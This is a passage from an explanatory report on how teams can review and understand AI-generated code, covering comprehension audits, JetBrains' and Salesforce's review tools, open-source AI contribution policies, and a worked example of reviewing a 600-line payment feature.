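A common recommendation is that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release, and that the team should record why it made the change. However, it is hard to tell whether that person understands it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select pieces of work at AI laboratories and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI. No one person would need to know everything, but the team would have to understand every key aspect between them. If they didn't, work on that piece would stop until they did.

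Nobody has tested these audits, but we can estimate what sampling could catch. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten randomly chosen pieces have an 89% chance of including at least one that it doesn't understand (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one piece out of 200 is a problem, the chance of including it is just 5%. Audits could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but would usually miss a single dangerous change.

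People can also memorise an explanation. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends asking students to modify their code some time later as well, which is harder to rehearse. A team could do the same by having the owner of a feature make a small change to it by hand a month later, which might take an hour.

Companies have put more effort into helping reviewers decide where to look. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that agents present every line with the same apparent confidence, so a careful reviewer has to read everything, which becomes impractical as changes grow. JetBrains proposes matching effort to risk. Reviewers begin with an overview of the change, then assess each file, and finally read "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that work on their own.

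The framework comes from *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed it with 17 practitioners, then surveyed people who had watched a video of a prototype. Of the 43 respondents, 63% expected it to reduce their review effort, but nobody had used it on real work. About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, and JetBrains sells development tools. The researchers also discarded 54 other survey responses that appeared to come from AI.

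The design is weaker for new files, because it treats files and lines that people have seldom changed as riskier, and a new file has no history to judge by. At the online shop, somebody would still have to recognise that the new payment code is dangerous.

*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, describes a similar redesign at the business software company Salesforce. AI tools had increased the volume of code by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Yet the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. The company took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with the changes.

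Salesforce built a system called Prizm that groups edits by purpose instead of by file, so that a reviewer can read a change to the database together with the matching change to the web page. It also uses past defects to flag risky code, with reasons that reviewers can check. The analysis takes up to five minutes for a large pull request, but runs in the background. Appajodu and Boyapati, who work at Salesforce, say early use shows that the approach can scale, but they give no figures on missed faults or reviewers' understanding.

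Teams can also limit how many changes are open at once. The reviewer in the earlier queue example can clear 10 pull requests a day but receives 12. If the team refuses new ones whenever four are open, the average wait is about a quarter of a day, but the team turns away about 28% of submissions. A cap gives developers a reason to drop changes that aren't worth the attention, though it doesn't make review faster. Developers may also combine several changes into one to get around the cap, so it works best with a limit on the size of each pull request.

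### Open-source policies on AI contributions

Some open-source projects have turned such advice into rules. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) found that the aims of policies on AI contributions include protecting maintainers' attention, keeping people accountable and preserving ways for newcomers to learn.

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found policies in 245 of them, about 12%. They added policies from 36 other well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

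| What the policy does | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-assisted code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI-assisted code | 14.9% |
| Requires substantial human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

Projects don't seem to be getting stricter about whether to allow AI. An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), found that 78% of 118 policies allowed it, although the later study covered more projects. Many policies also include measures against poor contributions, most commonly closing bad pull requests quickly, banning users and refusing contributions from fully autonomous agents. Some projects cap the number of pull requests.

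There is little evidence about whether the policies work. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich in which projects that adopted AI policies had more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review. The policies may have caused this, or maintainers who care about review may be more likely to write a policy. More discussion also doesn't mean that reviewers find more faults. AI labels have had mixed effects in experiments.

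Accountability has somewhat better support. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A rule that contributors must answer for their code might therefore encourage them to read it. But maintainers can't easily enforce a rule that contributors must understand their code, because a contributor can paste the maintainers' questions into a chatbot and send back the answers.

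### Taking a 600-line change through review

The online shop's split-payment feature shows how a team might combine these practices. The developer who asked for the feature owns it, and a colleague reviews it. The times below are invented.

Before the agent writes any code, it produces a one-page plan. Under the plan, if the second card fails, the shop will refund the first card and cancel the order. The owner knows the shop would rather keep the order open for a day so the customer can try another card. Correcting this in the plan takes a minute, but correcting it after the code is written could mean another 600 lines to review. The reviewer also notices that the plan omits delivery fees, which the shop refunds separately. Plan review reduces overload later because the owner and the reviewer both know what to expect, but it can't show whether the code follows the plan.

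The agent then splits its work into five parts: 90 lines that change the database, 160 that charge and refund cards, 150 for the checkout page, 140 of tests and 60 that only rename things. The owner checks that each part works when added in order. Splitting the work also reduces overload, though the team has to read the database and card code together to see how they interact.

Both people spend an hour on those 250 lines, starting with the refund code instead of the first file alphabetically. The owner spends another 20 minutes on the tests and 10 on the checkout page, and automated checks handle the renaming. This helps prevent thin review because most of the time goes to code where a mistake would cost customers money. The danger is that the team misjudges the risk, for example by missing that a "renaming" edit also changes how the shop rounds prices.

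Before running the code, the owner writes down what should happen in three awkward cases. In one, a customer splits a $100 order into $70 and $30, the second card fails, and the customer doesn't try another card within a day. The owner predicts a refund of $70. If the program refunds $50, the team has found a bug that tests with equal splits would miss. If the program is right and the prediction is wrong, the owner has found something they misunderstood about it. Predicting every value would take far longer, and Kazemitabaar's experiments give little reason to think the extra time would be worthwhile.

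Finally, the owner spends ten minutes explaining to the reviewer, without AI, how a payment can fail and why the order stays open. The reviewer asks a question the owner hasn't prepared for, such as what would break if the shop allowed three cards. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, most rejected explanations only repeated the request or the names in the code, which is harder to do when answering an unexpected question. The owner saves the reasons in a short note beside the code.

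| Step | Harm it mainly addresses | Combined time for both people |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Overload | 20 min |
| Splitting | Overload | 15 min |
| Risk-based reading | Thin review | 150 min |
| Prediction | Weak understanding | 15 min |
| Explanation and note | Weak understanding, thin review | 20 min |
| Total | | 3 h 40 min |

If both people only read all 600 lines, at 400 lines an hour, they would need three hours between them, so the extra steps add about 40 minutes. Even with the agent's half hour, the whole process is much quicker than writing the feature by hand, which might take two or three days. But two people who did nothing else could handle only about four such changes a day, so the team would have to reserve the process for code like payments and rely on tests and a quick look for a routine that resizes product photos.

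None of these steps does much about slower learning. If the owner has never used the payment company's library and will have to maintain this code, they could write the refund routine themselves before looking at the agent's version, which might take an afternoon.
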